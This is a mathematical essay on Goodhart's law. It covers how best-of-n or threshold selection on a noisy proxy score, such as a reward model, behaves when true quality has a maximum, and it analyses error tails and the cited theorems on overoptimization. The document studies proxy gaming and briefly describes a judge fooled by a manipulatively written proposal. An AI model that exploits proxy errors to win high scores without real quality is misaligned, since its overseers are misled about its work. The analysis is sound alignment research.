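# Selecting hard on a noisy score when the true goal has a maximum

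## A goal with a ceiling and a score without one

Selecting on a noisy score means ranking candidates by an imperfect measurement of some quality and keeping the top ones. Examiners do this with marks, and AI developers do it when they generate many answers to a question and keep the one an automatic grader rates highest. In a special case, the quality has a maximum but the score does not.

Suppose that quality runs from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect), and that a judge scores each candidate with some error, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, on a scale with no top. With enough candidates, one will eventually score 2. Since quality can't exceed 1, at least half of that score is error. The winner could be a perfect candidate with an error of 1 or a mediocre one with an error of 1.5. Which is more likely depends on how the judge errs, particularly on how rare very large errors are.

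The *goal*, V, is the quantity the chooser wants. The *score*, or proxy, U, is the number the chooser ranks by. The *error*, X, is the score minus the goal, so U = V + X. The *ceiling*, b, is the smallest value that the goal never exceeds. Fraga Alves and Neves (2013), in *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain*, use the statistician's term for it, the right endpoint, which is the upper limit of the values x for which the probability of a draw at or below x is less than 1. The ceiling depends on the candidates, not the marking scale. If a form allows marks up to 10 but no candidate could be better than 9.2, then b is 9.2. The *shortfall*, D = b − V, is how far a candidate lies below the ceiling. Rearranging gives X = (U − b) + D, so when a score is above the ceiling, its error equals the excess plus the candidate's shortfall.

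Writing U = V + X assumes nothing, because the error X is defined as the score U minus the goal V. The substantive assumption is that X is independent of V, meaning that the judge makes the same mistakes, equally often, about excellent and poor candidates. This is a strong assumption, and many real judges violate it. For example, a polished but empty proposal may attract errors that a plain one doesn't. It is still a natural starting point, because any harm that appears under it comes from noise alone. The average error doesn't have to be zero, since a nonzero average shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

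The popular wording of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law goes back to a 1975 paper on British monetary management, in which the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms that go by that name. In the simplest, called regressional, the score is the goal plus noise. In the extremal kind, the relation between score and goal changes far from ordinary cases.

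### Two ways to select

In *best-of-n selection*, the chooser draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. OpenAI, in a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, calls this perhaps the simplest way to optimise a proxy. It can also work well in practice. For WebGPT, a question-answering system that could browse the web, taking the best of 64 answers beat the version that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning. In *threshold selection*, the chooser keeps every candidate whose score exceeds a level t. Manheim and Garrabrant use this approach in their model, where a regulator permits only system states whose metric reaches a cut-off. Raising n or t makes selection stronger.

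Keeping the best of n candidates is roughly like keeping any candidate that scores above a threshold t when n × P(U > t) is about 1, meaning that a pool of n contains on average one candidate above t. For example, if one candidate in a thousand scores above t, the matching n is about a thousand. Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026), in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*, use the same rule to find the typical size of the largest of n draws.

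The threshold t matches a best-of-n contest only roughly, because the number of candidates above t varies from pool to pool. When n × P(U > t) approaches a constant as n grows, the distribution of that number approaches a Poisson distribution with the constant as its mean, a classical result that *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) sets out. With a mean of 1, about 37% of pools contain no candidate above t, 37% contain exactly one, and 26% contain two or more. The winner of a best-of-n contest therefore beats t only about 63% of the time.

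A second comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how far the distribution of selected candidates is from that of the whole pool. OpenAI uses it to measure the amount of optimisation. For threshold selection, it equals the negative logarithm of the probability of clearing the threshold, which is log n when that probability is 1/n. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. The two values always differ by less than one nat, the unit of KL divergence when natural logarithms are used. Because the divergence grows only logarithmically with n, selecting hard with best-of-n takes many draws, about 60,000 to reach 10 nats.

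### How rare large errors are

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its centre. The important property of the error's tail is how fast it thins out. One way to measure this is to find what share of the errors beyond some large value also lie beyond a slightly larger one.

With *thin-tailed* error, such as the normal distribution, the share of errors above a threshold that also exceed it by another standard deviation shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. Of normal errors more than 5 standard deviations above the mean, only about 1 in 290 is also more than 6 above it. With *exponential-tailed* error, the share stays constant. The standard example is the Laplace distribution, which is two exponential curves back to back. About 24% of its errors beyond 5 standard deviations are also beyond 6, and the same share of those beyond 50 are also beyond 51. (Many papers call this light-tailed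 too, which causes some confusion.) With *heavy-tailed* error of the regular, long-tailed kind that the proofs need, the share rises towards 100%. For example, in Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the chance of exceeding a large value x shrinks like 1/x³. About 59% of its errors beyond 5 standard deviations are also beyond 6, and about 75% of those beyond 10 are also beyond 11.

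One example will serve for all the calculations that follow. The goal is uniform between 0 and 1, so every quality in that range is equally common and the ceiling is 1. The error has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, in three versions:

- normal, with density proportional to exp(−12.5x²);
- Laplace, with density proportional to exp(−7.07|x|);
- Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, with density proportional to 1/(1 + 25x²)².

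The last version needs rescaling because a Student's t variable with 3 degrees of freedom has variance 3. Multiplying it by 0.2/√3, about 0.115, brings its standard deviation to 0.2. The judge's errors then have the same average and standard deviation in all three versions. The table shows how often each version produces an error above a given size.

| Error | Above 0.4 | Above 0.6 | Above 1 | Above 2 |
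|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 44 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 3.5 million | about 1 in 10²³ |
| Laplace | 1 in 34 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 2.8 million |
| Student's t | 1 in 49 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 620 | 1 in 4,800 |

The heavy-tailed Student's t produces the fewest errors above two standard deviations (0.4). Above three, it and the Laplace produce nearly the same number. Even a perfect candidate needs an error of five standard deviations to score 2, and the normal produces far fewer errors that large than the other two do.

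By the correspondence rule, a typical winning score of around 2 requires about 94 million candidates if the error is normal, about 17,000 if it is Laplace, and about 1,600 if it is Student's t. A score of 2 is therefore much rarer with one judge than with another, although both judges have the same standard deviation.

### Three families of maxima

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, sorts distributions differently, by how the largest of n independent draws behaves as n grows. Statisticians subtract a suitable centre from the largest draw and divide by a suitable scale. If the distribution of the result approaches a fixed shape as n grows, that shape belongs to one of three families.

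The Weibull family describes the largest of many draws when the distribution has an upper endpoint a and its density near a behaves like a power of the remaining distance, (a − x)^(β−1) with β positive, according to Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2019) in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*. The uniform distribution is the case β = 1, and the best of n uniform draws typically lies about 1/n below the top. The Fréchet family applies to power-law tails, where the largest draw grows as a power of n. Pruszczyk and Schehr show that the largest of n draws from the Cauchy distribution, which is Student's t with 1 degree of freedom, is typically n/π, or about 318,000 in a million draws.

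The Gumbel family covers tails that fall faster than any power. The typical maximum of n draws grows without limit but slowly, as log n for the exponential distribution and in proportion to √(2 log n) for the normal. For a million draws, that is about 13.8 for an exponential with mean 1. For a standard normal, the formula gives 5.3, but the true figure is nearer 4.8, and Pruszczyk and Schehr warn that the corrections are large in the normal case. Majumdar and colleagues warn more broadly that convergence to the limiting shapes is so slow that simulations and experiments rarely display them.

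The Gumbel family includes the normal, the Laplace and the heavy-tailed lognormal, so these families do not correspond to the three tail types. Distributions within the family differ in how much the maximum varies from one pool to the next. For a tail like exp(−x^δ), Majumdar and colleagues give a spread proportional to (log n)^(1/δ − 1). This spread narrows as n grows when δ is above 1, as with the normal; stays fixed when δ = 1, the exponential case; and widens when δ is below 1. For a goal with a ceiling, the spread is probably more informative than the family name, because candidates' goal values can differ only by a limited amount, and how much that difference affects which candidate wins depends on how far apart the largest errors are.

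A distribution with a ceiling can belong to either the Weibull or the Gumbel family. Most familiar bounded distributions, including the uniform and the beta, are in the Weibull family. But if the density vanishes faster than any power as it nears the endpoint, the limit is Gumbel. Fraga Alves and Neves give several examples, the simplest of which is the Negative Fréchet distribution. With its shape parameter set to 1 and a ceiling of 1, the chance that a draw comes within a distance d of the ceiling is exp(−1/d). About 1 draw in 22,000 comes within 0.1, compared with 1 in 10 for the uniform. The best of a million draws is typically 0.07 short of the ceiling, while the best of a million uniform draws is short by about a millionth. If the goal had this distribution, even a judge who never erred would have trouble finding a nearly perfect candidate. The difference between the families also matters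 when estimating an unknown ceiling from data.

### From a score back to a goal

Best-of-n and threshold selection both use only a candidate's score. Once we know the winner scored u, its expected goal value is E[V | U = u], whether it beat n − 1 others or cleared a threshold. The winner's expected goal value is therefore the average of E[V | U = u] over the scores that win. If the error is unbounded, those scores grow without limit as selection strengthens. So if the goal has a floor as well as a ceiling, as in the example, and E[V | U = u] approaches a limit as u grows, the winner's expected goal value approaches the same limit under both forms of selection.

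So everything comes down to what a given score implies about the goal, and Bayes' rule supplies the answer:

given U = u, the density of V at v is proportional to f_V(v) × f_X(u − v).

Here f_V and f_X are the densities of the goal and the error. A candidate with goal v scores u only if its error is exactly u − v. The first factor is how common candidates with goal v are, and the second is how common that error is. Dividing by the integral of the product over all v makes the total probability 1. The second factor uses the same f_X for every v because the judge's error is independent of the goal; otherwise f_X would have to change with v.

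In the running example f_V equals 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so only the density of the error between u − 1 and u remains. If the score is 1.0, a goal of 0.9 requires an error of 0.1, and a goal of 0.5 requires an error of 0.5. Under normal error the goal of 0.9 is about 20 times as likely as the goal of 0.5. The ratio is about 17 under Laplace error and about 34 under Student's t. The ratio is highest under Student's t, despite its heavy tails, because a distribution that produces occasional huge errors can have a standard deviation of 0.2 only if most of its errors are small, and a score of 1.0 is not far enough out for the huge ones to matter.

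## What the ceiling guarantees by itself

A ceiling on the goal is enough to prove that, beyond some point, nearly all further gain in score is error, whatever the shape of the error's tail. It doesn't guarantee that the selected candidate's goal value ends up close to the ceiling, because that value can stop rising well below it.

### Where further score comes from

A score u above the ceiling b contains at least u − b of error. If the ceiling is positive, error therefore makes up at least 1 − b/u of the score, a share that tends to 1 as u grows. In the running example, where the goal is uniform between 0 and 1, the share is at least two thirds at a score of 3 and at least 90% at a score of 10. These bounds come from subtraction alone, so they hold even when the judge's errors depend on the goal.

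The same subtraction works for averages. A candidate drawn at random has an expected goal of E[V], and no selected candidate can have an expected goal above b, so selection of any strength adds at most b − E[V], which is 0.5 in the example. The expected top score has no such limit if scores have no upper bound. Some positive fraction p of candidates then scores above any given level, and the chance that none of n draws does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to zero as n grows, so the top score eventually passes every level.

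Suppose selection has already raised the expected goal to g. However much further the expected score rises, the goal can account for at most b − g of the increase. If g is 0.8 in the example, at most 0.2 of the next 10 points of expected score come from the goal and at least 9.8 come from error. This proves the claim about error for any tail, but only over long stretches. The expected goal could stay constant for a while and then rise by at most the remaining gap.

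A small example shows why the goal need not reach its ceiling. Let the goal be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the error start at 0 with a density that halves with every additional unit. A candidate that scores 5 has either a goal of 1 and an error of 4, or a goal of 0 and an error of 5. Errors of 4 are twice as common as errors of 5, so the odds are two to one that the goal is 1, and the expected goal is 2/3. A candidate that scores 50 has an error of 49 or 50, which gives the same odds and the same expected goal. Above a score of 1, each extra point adds only error, and the expected goal stays at 2/3.

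With normal error, the odds on the good candidate would instead grow without limit as the score rose, and the expected goal would approach 1. With Student's t error, the odds would fall towards even, and the expected goal would approach 0.5. The subtraction gives the same result in each case because it uses only the sizes of the score and the goal. The value that the expected goal approaches depends on how much more common a large error is than a slightly larger one.

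Suppose a developer pays experts to measure the true quality of the winning answers at several values of n, and quality levels off at 0.7. The developer can conclude that a larger n is probably a waste of money, but 0.7 may not be the best the model can write.

### How fast the top score grows

The growth rates from the previous section apply to the error X once its scale is included. For normal error with standard deviation σ, the largest of n errors is typically about σ√(2 ln n). For an exponential tail of scale s, where P(X > x) falls like exp(−x/s), it is typically about s ln n. For a power-law tail of index ν, where P(X > x) falls like 1/x^ν, it grows like n^(1/ν).

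The normal rate is also an upper limit for errors that aren't normally distributed, provided their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. *GEM* (2026), a paper on choosing among candidate actions in reinforcement learning, considers this case. The chance that at least one of n errors exceeds x is at most the sum of the n separate chances, which is at most n × exp(−x²/2σ²). Integrating over x bounds the expected maximum at the order of σ√(2 ln n). This argument doesn't require the errors to be independent. If a judge overrates a whole batch of similar answers together, the top error may grow more slowly than this, but not faster.

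These rates are for the error, but the top score grows at the same rate because the goal adds only a bounded amount to each score. In the running example, every score lies between the candidate's error and that error plus 1, so the top score in any pool lies between the largest error and the largest error plus 1. The chance of a score above t also lies between the chance of an error above t and the chance of an error above t − 1, so adding a bounded goal can't turn a heavy tail into a thin one, or the reverse.

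The table gives the typical top score in the running example, taken as the level that one candidate in n exceeds.

| Candidates | Normal | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| 10,000 | 1.58 | 1.93 | 3.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 12.4 |

With a hundred candidates, the three judges' top scores are nearly impossible to tell apart. With a million, error makes up at least 45% of the top score if the errors are normal, at least 61% if they are Laplace and at least 92% if they are Student's t. Reaching a score of 10, where at least nine tenths of the score must be error, takes about half a million candidates with Student's t errors, about 6 × 10²⁸ with Laplace errors and about 10⁴⁴⁴ with normal errors. With normal errors, the share of error in the top score does approach 100% as the pool grows, but it gets close only in pools larger than anyone will ever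 draw.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) describes the usual textbook case, where the goal has no ceiling. The selected candidate's gain in score grows like √(2 ln N) for N candidates. A fixed share ρ² of that gain is goal and the remaining 1 − ρ² is error, where ρ is the correlation between goal and score. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Kwa and Thomas, 2023) gives the matching formula for a normal goal with independent normal error. If the goal V and the score U both have mean zero, the expected goal at a score of t is t × Cov(U, V)/Var(U).

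If the goal in the running example were normal with the same variance, 1/12, that ratio would be 0.68. The goal would supply 68% of every extra point of score, however many draws were taken. With the ceiling, its long-run share is zero. Theorems about unbounded goals therefore need care when the goal has a maximum. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that selecting on a high enough score makes the expected goal arbitrarily large if the error is independent and thin-tailed, but they assume a goal with no upper bound.

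### Never worse than a random draw

The ceiling caps the expected value of the goal. If the error is independent of the goal, threshold selection also can't make that expected value lower than it would be for a random draw. Kwa and Thomas leave the short proof as an exercise.

Because the error is independent of the goal, candidates whose error is a given value x have the same distribution of goals as everyone else, with average E[V]. A candidate in this group clears the threshold t when its goal exceeds t − x. Removing the candidates with the lowest goals can't lower the group's average, so those that remain average at least E[V]. This is true for every x, and the selected candidates are a mixture of these groups, so they also average at least E[V]. In symbols, E[V | V + X > t] ≥ E[V] for every t.

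The result extends to best-of-n. A candidate wins if its score exceeds the highest score among its rivals, and that threshold is independent of the candidate's own goal and error. By the argument just given, the candidate's expected goal when it wins is at least E[V], whatever the threshold.

The proof doesn't use the ceiling or the error's tail. It shows only that candidates above any threshold have an expected goal at least as high as the overall average. Raising the threshold can still lower their expected goal, and candidates with one exact score can be much worse than average. Suppose that the goal is 0 or 1 with equal probability and that the error is 0, 2, 4 and so on, each value half as likely as the one before. Every candidate with an odd score then has a goal of 1, and every candidate with an even score has a goal of 0, so choosing a 4 over a 3 gives the worst outcome instead of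 the best. Candidates who score above 2.5 have an average goal of 2/3, and those above 3.5 average 1/2. The average keeps alternating between these values as the threshold rises, so it never drops below the 1/2 expected from a random draw.

Kwa and Thomas call a return to the average "catastrophic Goodhart". One reader of their post objected that ending where you started is not a catastrophe, and that an AI company might take the theorem as proof that hard selection does no harm. Kwa and Thomas replied that they had in mind machine learning's "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model trained on a new task completely loses its ability to do an old one. They also pointed out that the average may itself be bad. A safety technique has failed if it leaves a model no better aligned than before.

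How reassuring the lower limit is depends on how good a random candidate is, which varies a lot. An average essay from a decent class is harmless, but an average plan for running a power station is dangerous if the generator writes mostly bad plans. The limit also assumes that the error is independent of the goal. When the size of the error varies with the goal, hard selection can do worse than a random draw.

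### Three tests of a failed proxy

Researchers use at least three tests of whether a proxy "fails" under strong selection: the correlation between goal and score among the selected candidates, the expected goal of those candidates, and the goal gained per extra unit of score. These tests can lead to different conclusions about the same case.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) compute the correlation between goal and score among the top fraction α of candidates by score, and let α shrink. They call the result a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation is near zero, meaning that further selection is useless, and a strong one if it is negative, meaning that further selection is harmful.

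The goal distribution changes from theorem to theorem. When the error is exponential or follows a power law, the goal is uniform between 0 and 1, so those results concern a goal with a ceiling. When the error is normal, the goal is also normal and has no ceiling. In another theorem, both the goal and the error follow power laws.

The correlation between score and goal among the selected candidates can fall to zero whether the expected goal grows without limit, approaches its ceiling or stops short of it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the goal and the error are independent and normal, the correlation falls to zero very slowly as the threshold rises, and they describe this as a very weak Goodhart's law. But this is the textbook case from above, in which the expected goal rises without limit, by a fixed share of every extra point of score. The correlation falls only because the selected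 scores bunch together just above the threshold while the goals behind them remain as spread out as before. If the error is still normal but the goal has a ceiling, the correlation again falls to zero while the selected candidates become nearly perfect. If the goal is uniform and the error is exponential, the correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain threshold, and the expected goal stays at a constant that can be anywhere between the average and the ceiling.

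A negative correlation is more informative, but the selected candidates can still be better on average than the whole pool. The correlation turns negative when the error has a power-law tail, because errors above a high bar then tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to the bar. In the running example with Student's t errors and a threshold of 3, a worthless candidate needs an error above 3 and a perfect one needs an error above 2. The worthless candidates that are selected beat the threshold by about 1.5 on average, and the perfect ones by about 1, so the worse candidates tend to have higher scores. The selected group still has an average goal of about 0.60, compared with 0.5 for the whole pool.

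El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, based on their power-law results, that it can be counter-productive to keep a smaller fraction of the pool than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation across the whole pool. This threshold is 48% for a correlation of 0.9. The supporting theorem is for errors that are very small compared with the spread of the goal, and the rule looks far too cautious for larger errors. In the running example the correlation is 0.82, so following the rule would mean keeping at least the top 69%. The average goal would then be at most 0.66, even if the scores had no error, whereas keeping the top 6% gives 0.87 with Student's t errors. The correlation across the pool is also a poor guide to the result of very hard selection, since it depends only on the variances and is 0.82 for all three versions of the error.

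*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats a negative correlation and a falling expected goal as parts of one "strong" regime. They often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, if three selected candidates have scores of 1, 2 and 10 and goal values of 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is negative, but raising the threshold to exclude the lowest scorer raises the average goal value from 1/3 to 1/2.

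The expected goal is the most useful of the three for someone who has to use the selected candidate. If it converges as selection strengthens, its limit can be at the ceiling (saturation), between the average and the ceiling (a plateau), at the average, or below the average. Independent error rules out the last case. The word "strong" is ambiguous here too, because its strictest definition requires the goal to fall to its minimum. A uniform goal with independent power-law error is a strong case by the correlation test but can't be one by that definition, because independent error prevents the expected goal from settling below the average.

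When a goal has a maximum, the gain in the goal per unit of score shrinks toward zero as the score keeps rising, even for a proxy that reliably finds nearly perfect candidates. This ratio is therefore a poor test of whether to select on the proxy at all, though it is useful for deciding when to stop drawing more candidates.

### Regressional or extremal?

People can reasonably disagree about whether a ceiling problem is the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, where the score is the goal plus normal noise, or the extremal kind, where the relation between score and goal changes far from ordinary cases. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional kind unavoidable, since any inexact measure must diverge from the goal in the tail.

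The case for calling it regressional is that the running example with normal error is exactly their regressional model. The judge errs in the same way on every candidate, good or bad, and does not change when the scores get high. Kwa and Thomas classify their own work as regressional, and say they assumed independence because they wanted to study the regressional kind.

The case for calling it extremal begins with how a straight line fitted to a large sample of ordinary candidates fails at high scores. On that line, the expected goal rises by about 0.68 for each point of score and passes the maximum goal of 1 at a score of 1.24, which is roughly the top score among a hundred candidates. At a score of 2 the line predicts an impossible goal of 1.51, while the true figure with normal errors is 0.96. Manheim and Garrabrant call this subtype model insufficiency, in which a simple approximation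 works where people collected the data and fails where selection leads. Their example is fitting a low-degree polynomial to a relationship whose higher-order terms are small in the observed range. If the goal were normally distributed, with the same noise, the straight line would be correct at every score, so the noise is not what makes the relationship curve.

Part of the disagreement comes from reading the relation in opposite directions. The distribution of scores for a given goal is the same everywhere, which favours the regressional label. The expected goal for a given score flattens out, which favours the extremal label, because Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for regime change, their other extremal subtype, also goes from the score to the goal. However, their formula has a sharp break at some score, while the curve here bends gradually.

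If the chooser learns the ceiling and the error's distribution and replaces the straight line with the correct curve, the impossible predictions disappear, so that part of the failure was extremal. The winner's score of 2 still contains more than 1 point of error, which knowing the curve cannot remove. That part is regressional, and it is the larger part as long as the error is independent of the goal. Another reader of Kwa and Thomas's post thought this assumption implausible for the cases that matter most. The reader argued that an expert who judges ordinary research proposals well may misjudge one written with superhuman skill at manipulation, and that such mistakes would look nothing like independent noise. Kwa and Thomas agreed that independence is a strong assumption, and one of them wrote that the extremal kind of failure is probably more important overall.

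## Thin-tailed error brings the goal to its ceiling, slowly

If the judge's errors are normal and independent of the goal, the winner's expected goal rises all the way to the ceiling, which the ceiling alone couldn't guarantee. But it rises very slowly, and we can see why by writing Bayes' rule in terms of the shortfall.

Suppose the errors have mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A candidate with score u and shortfall D has an error of (u − b) + D, so

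given U = u, the density of D is proportional to f_V(b − D) × exp(−(u − b + D)²/2σ²).

Expanding the square gives (u − b)² + 2(u − b)D + D². The first term is the same for every candidate with score u, so it cancels when we make the probabilities add up to 1. What remains is

f_V(b − D) × exp(−(u − b)D/σ² − D²/2σ²).

The first factor is how common candidates with that shortfall are. The second makes large shortfalls less likely, and this effect gets stronger as the score rises. In the running example, where the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and σ is 0.2, a candidate 0.1 below perfect is about 25% as likely as a perfect one when the score is 1.5, and about 7% as likely when the score is 2.

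At high scores only small shortfalls matter, so the only part of the goal's distribution that counts is the part next to the ceiling. Suppose the density there behaves like D^(α−1) for some positive α. With α = 1 the density is level right up to the ceiling, as in the uniform case, and with α = 2 it slopes down to zero in a straight line. The shortfalls that matter are then of the order of σ²/(u − b), which makes the term D²/2σ² negligible when u is large. Dropping it leaves

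D^(α−1) × exp(−(u − b)D/σ²),

which is a gamma distribution with shape α (for α = 1, simply an exponential distribution). Its mean is the expected shortfall:

E[D | U = u] ≈ ασ²/(u − b).

*Concentration of Measure for Radial Distributions and Consequences for Statistical Modeling* (2016) gives the same limit for a bounded quantity whose density is multiplied by u^d, with d growing. This factor pushes the quantity towards its upper bound. If the original density follows a power law near that bound, the remaining gap multiplied by d converges to a gamma distribution. The paper uses b for the power-law exponent, which is α − 1 here, so its shape parameter is b + 1.

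For best-of-n, the top score exceeds the ceiling by roughly σ√(2 ln n) when n is large, so the expected shortfall is about

ασ/√(2 ln n).

The shortfall tends to zero, but only as fast as 1/√(ln n). Halving it requires doubling the excess u − b, which in the limit means quadrupling ln n, or raising n to the fourth power.

### The running example

When the goal is uniform, we can calculate its expected value without the approximation. At a score of u, the error follows the normal distribution restricted to values between u − 1 and u. The expected goal is u minus the mean of that restricted distribution. The table gives the expected goal at each score, along with the pool size in which one candidate on average beats that score. The last column gives the slope of the expected goal, calculated from an identity derived below.

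| Score | Candidates | Expected goal | Goal gained per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 13 | 0.840 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 2,500 | 0.935 | 0.089 |
| 2.0 | 94 million | 0.963 | 0.033 |
| 3.0 | 7 × 10²⁴ | 0.980 | 0.0095 |

Raising the score from 1.5 to 2 takes about 37,000 times as many candidates. The expected goal rises by only 0.027, so about 95% of the extra score is error. Reaching an expected goal of 0.99 takes a score of about 4.98 and a pool of some 10⁹⁰ candidates, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

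Most of the benefit comes from light selection. With thirteen candidates, the top score is typically 1, and the expected goal at that score is 0.84. That is enough for someone who needs a good candidate rather than a nearly perfect one. The risk of picking a bad candidate also falls quickly as the top score rises. A candidate with a score of 1.5 has a 78% chance of a goal above 0.9, and one with a score of 2 has a 93% chance. The chance that a candidate with a score of 2 is below average is about one in ten million.

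At these pool sizes, σ²/(u − b) overestimates the shortfall and σ/√(2 ln n) underestimates it. At a score of 1.5, the true shortfall is 0.065. The first formula gives 0.08, and the second gives 0.051 for 2,500 candidates. At a score of 2, the true shortfall is 0.037, and the formulas give 0.040 and 0.033. Both approximations are good enough to show how the shortfall shrinks, but I wouldn't trust either to give its exact size in a pool of a few thousand.

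From a pool of 2,500 uniform draws, a judge who made no errors would typically pick a candidate about 0.0004 below the ceiling. The noisy judge's typical winner is 0.065 below it, so about 160 candidates in the pool are better. Selecting from a larger pool improves the winner but also increases the number of better candidates passed over, to about 3.5 million in a pool of 94 million.

The best-of-n formula is proportional to σ but depends only weakly on n, so a more accurate judge usually helps more than a larger pool. If σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the typical winner among 2,500 candidates has an expected shortfall of about 0.034, slightly less than with the original judge and 94 million candidates.

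### Goal gained per point of score

For normal error there is an exact expression for how much the expected goal rises with the score. Written in terms of v, the density of the goal given a score of u is proportional to

f_V(v) × exp(−v²/2σ²) × exp(uv/σ²).

Only the last factor involves both u and v. Raising u by a small amount h multiplies the weight on each v by exp(hv/σ²), or about 1 + hv/σ². This moves probability from low values of v to high ones. The mean then changes by h/σ² times the covariance of v with itself, which is its variance. So

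slope of E[V | U = u] = Var(V | U = u)/σ².

Dytso, Poor and Shamai (2021), in *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise*, derive this identity as a special case of a broader one and credit it to Hatsel and Nolte. It holds for any distribution of the goal, with or without a ceiling.

In words, another point of score is useful to the extent that the chooser is still unsure how good the candidate is. If V is normal, the variance given the score is the same at every score, which is why the textbook case gains a fixed amount of goal per point for ever. With a ceiling, a high score leaves less and less room for doubt about the goal, because nearly all the remaining candidates are squeezed against the top. The gamma distribution above has variance ασ⁴/(u − b)², so the slope falls like

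ασ²/(u − b)².

The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/(u − b), and the gain per point shrinks in proportion to 1/(u − b)². For a pool of size n, the gain per point is about α/(2 ln n).

In the table, the goal rises by 0.91 points per point of score at a score of 0.5, which is around the middle of the range, where the ceiling hardly matters. The rate falls to 0.36 at a score of 1 and to less than 0.01 at 3.

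A related formula gives the expected goal itself. Dytso and colleagues trace it to the statistician Herbert Robbins, who credited Maurice Tweedie:

E[V | U = u] = u + σ² × (slope of ln f_U at u),

where f_U is the density of the scores. At a score of 2 in the running example the slope of ln f_U is about −25.9. Multiplying by 0.04 gives −1.037, so the expected goal is 0.963, as before. The formula doesn't mention the distribution of the goal, so a chooser who knows σ could in principle estimate how good the winner is from the scores alone. The difficulty is that the winner sits at the far end of the pool, exactly where there are too few scores to estimate a slope well.

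Because a variance can't be negative, the identity also means that, with independent normal error, the expected goal never falls as the score rises, though a ceiling can flatten the curve.

### How crowded the ceiling is

So far the result depends on α, which describes how many candidates are close to perfect. The ceiling's height does not determine α. For example, two essay generators might both be able to produce a perfect essay, but one might do it often and the other almost never.

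The easiest case is a goal with many candidates exactly at the ceiling. Dytso and colleagues give an example where the goal is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Its expected value at a score of y is tanh(y/σ²). With σ = 1, the expected goal is 0.76 at a score of 1, 0.964 at 2 and 0.995 at 3. The gap to the ceiling eventually shrinks by a factor of about 7.4 for each extra point of score, because there are no candidates just below the ceiling that could be mistaken for perfect ones.

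Usually some candidates fall just short of the maximum. Suppose that one candidate in ten is perfect and the rest have goal values spread uniformly between 0 and 1. At a high score u, the chance that the candidate isn't perfect is about 9σ²/(u − b), and an imperfect candidate falls short by about σ²/(u − b) on average. The expected shortfall is the product, about 9σ⁴/(u − b)². It shrinks as the inverse square of the excess, which is slower than in the two-valued example but faster than for a uniform goal.

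At the other extreme are edges as thin as that of the Negative Fréchet distribution described earlier. An example is a density proportional to exp(−1/D). Two pressures now act on the shortfall. The rarity of excellent candidates contributes 1/D to the exponent and the score contributes (u − b)D/σ². Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

D = √(σ²/(u − b)).

The winner's shortfall clusters around this value. Under best-of-n selection, it shrinks like (ln n)^(−1/4), so halving it requires multiplying ln n by sixteen.

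The table compares the four shapes under the same normal error, which has a standard deviation of 0.2. In each case the goal lies between 0 and 1.

| Goal near the ceiling | Shortfall at high scores | At a score of 1.5 | At a score of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten perfect, others uniform | 9(σ²/(u − b))² | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| Uniform (α = 1) | σ²/(u − b) | 0.065 | 0.037 |
| Falling to zero in a straight line (α = 2) | 2σ²/(u − b) | 0.120 | 0.072 |
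| Proportional to exp(−1/D) | √(σ²/(u − b)) | 0.263 | 0.205 |

The comparison is at equal scores, which makes the thin edges look better than they are, because a high score takes more candidates to reach when good candidates are rare. With α = 2, reaching a score of 2 takes about 1.3 billion candidates instead of 94 million.

In the last row, a winner with a score of 2 still has a true value of only about 0.8, even though the limit is 1 and the judge is as good as in the uniform case. So few candidates are near the top that a high score more likely comes from a fairly good candidate with a large error. Fraga Alves and Neves note that there is demand for distributions with this kind of edge as models of real phenomena, such as the best marks in athletics.

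There is some order behind these shapes. Normal error multiplies a fixed curve by exp(uv/σ²), a factor that grows steeper with the score. This operation is called exponential tilting, and statisticians had already studied it for other reasons. *Limit laws for exponential families* (Balkema, Klüppelberg and Resnick, 1999) proved that as the tilt increases, the distribution, suitably centred and scaled, can approach only a normal or a gamma shape. *Domains of attraction for exponential families* (2003), by the same three authors, worked out which starting distributions lead to which limit. A power-law edge gives the gamma limit, and the exp(−1/D) edge gives the normal one, in which the shortfall varies little compared with its average.

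### A lemma about the opposite case

In the literature on AI, the most cited result for normal noise is a lemma in an appendix to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The lemma assumes that the goal is normal, with no ceiling, and that the noise is either normal or confined to within δ of its mean. Its bounded case therefore does not apply to a goal with a ceiling.

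The letters invite the mistake. Gao and colleagues call the goal X and the noise Z, whereas later work building on them, like the notation here, uses X for the error. In the present notation, the lemma gives

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) × Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) + a remainder.

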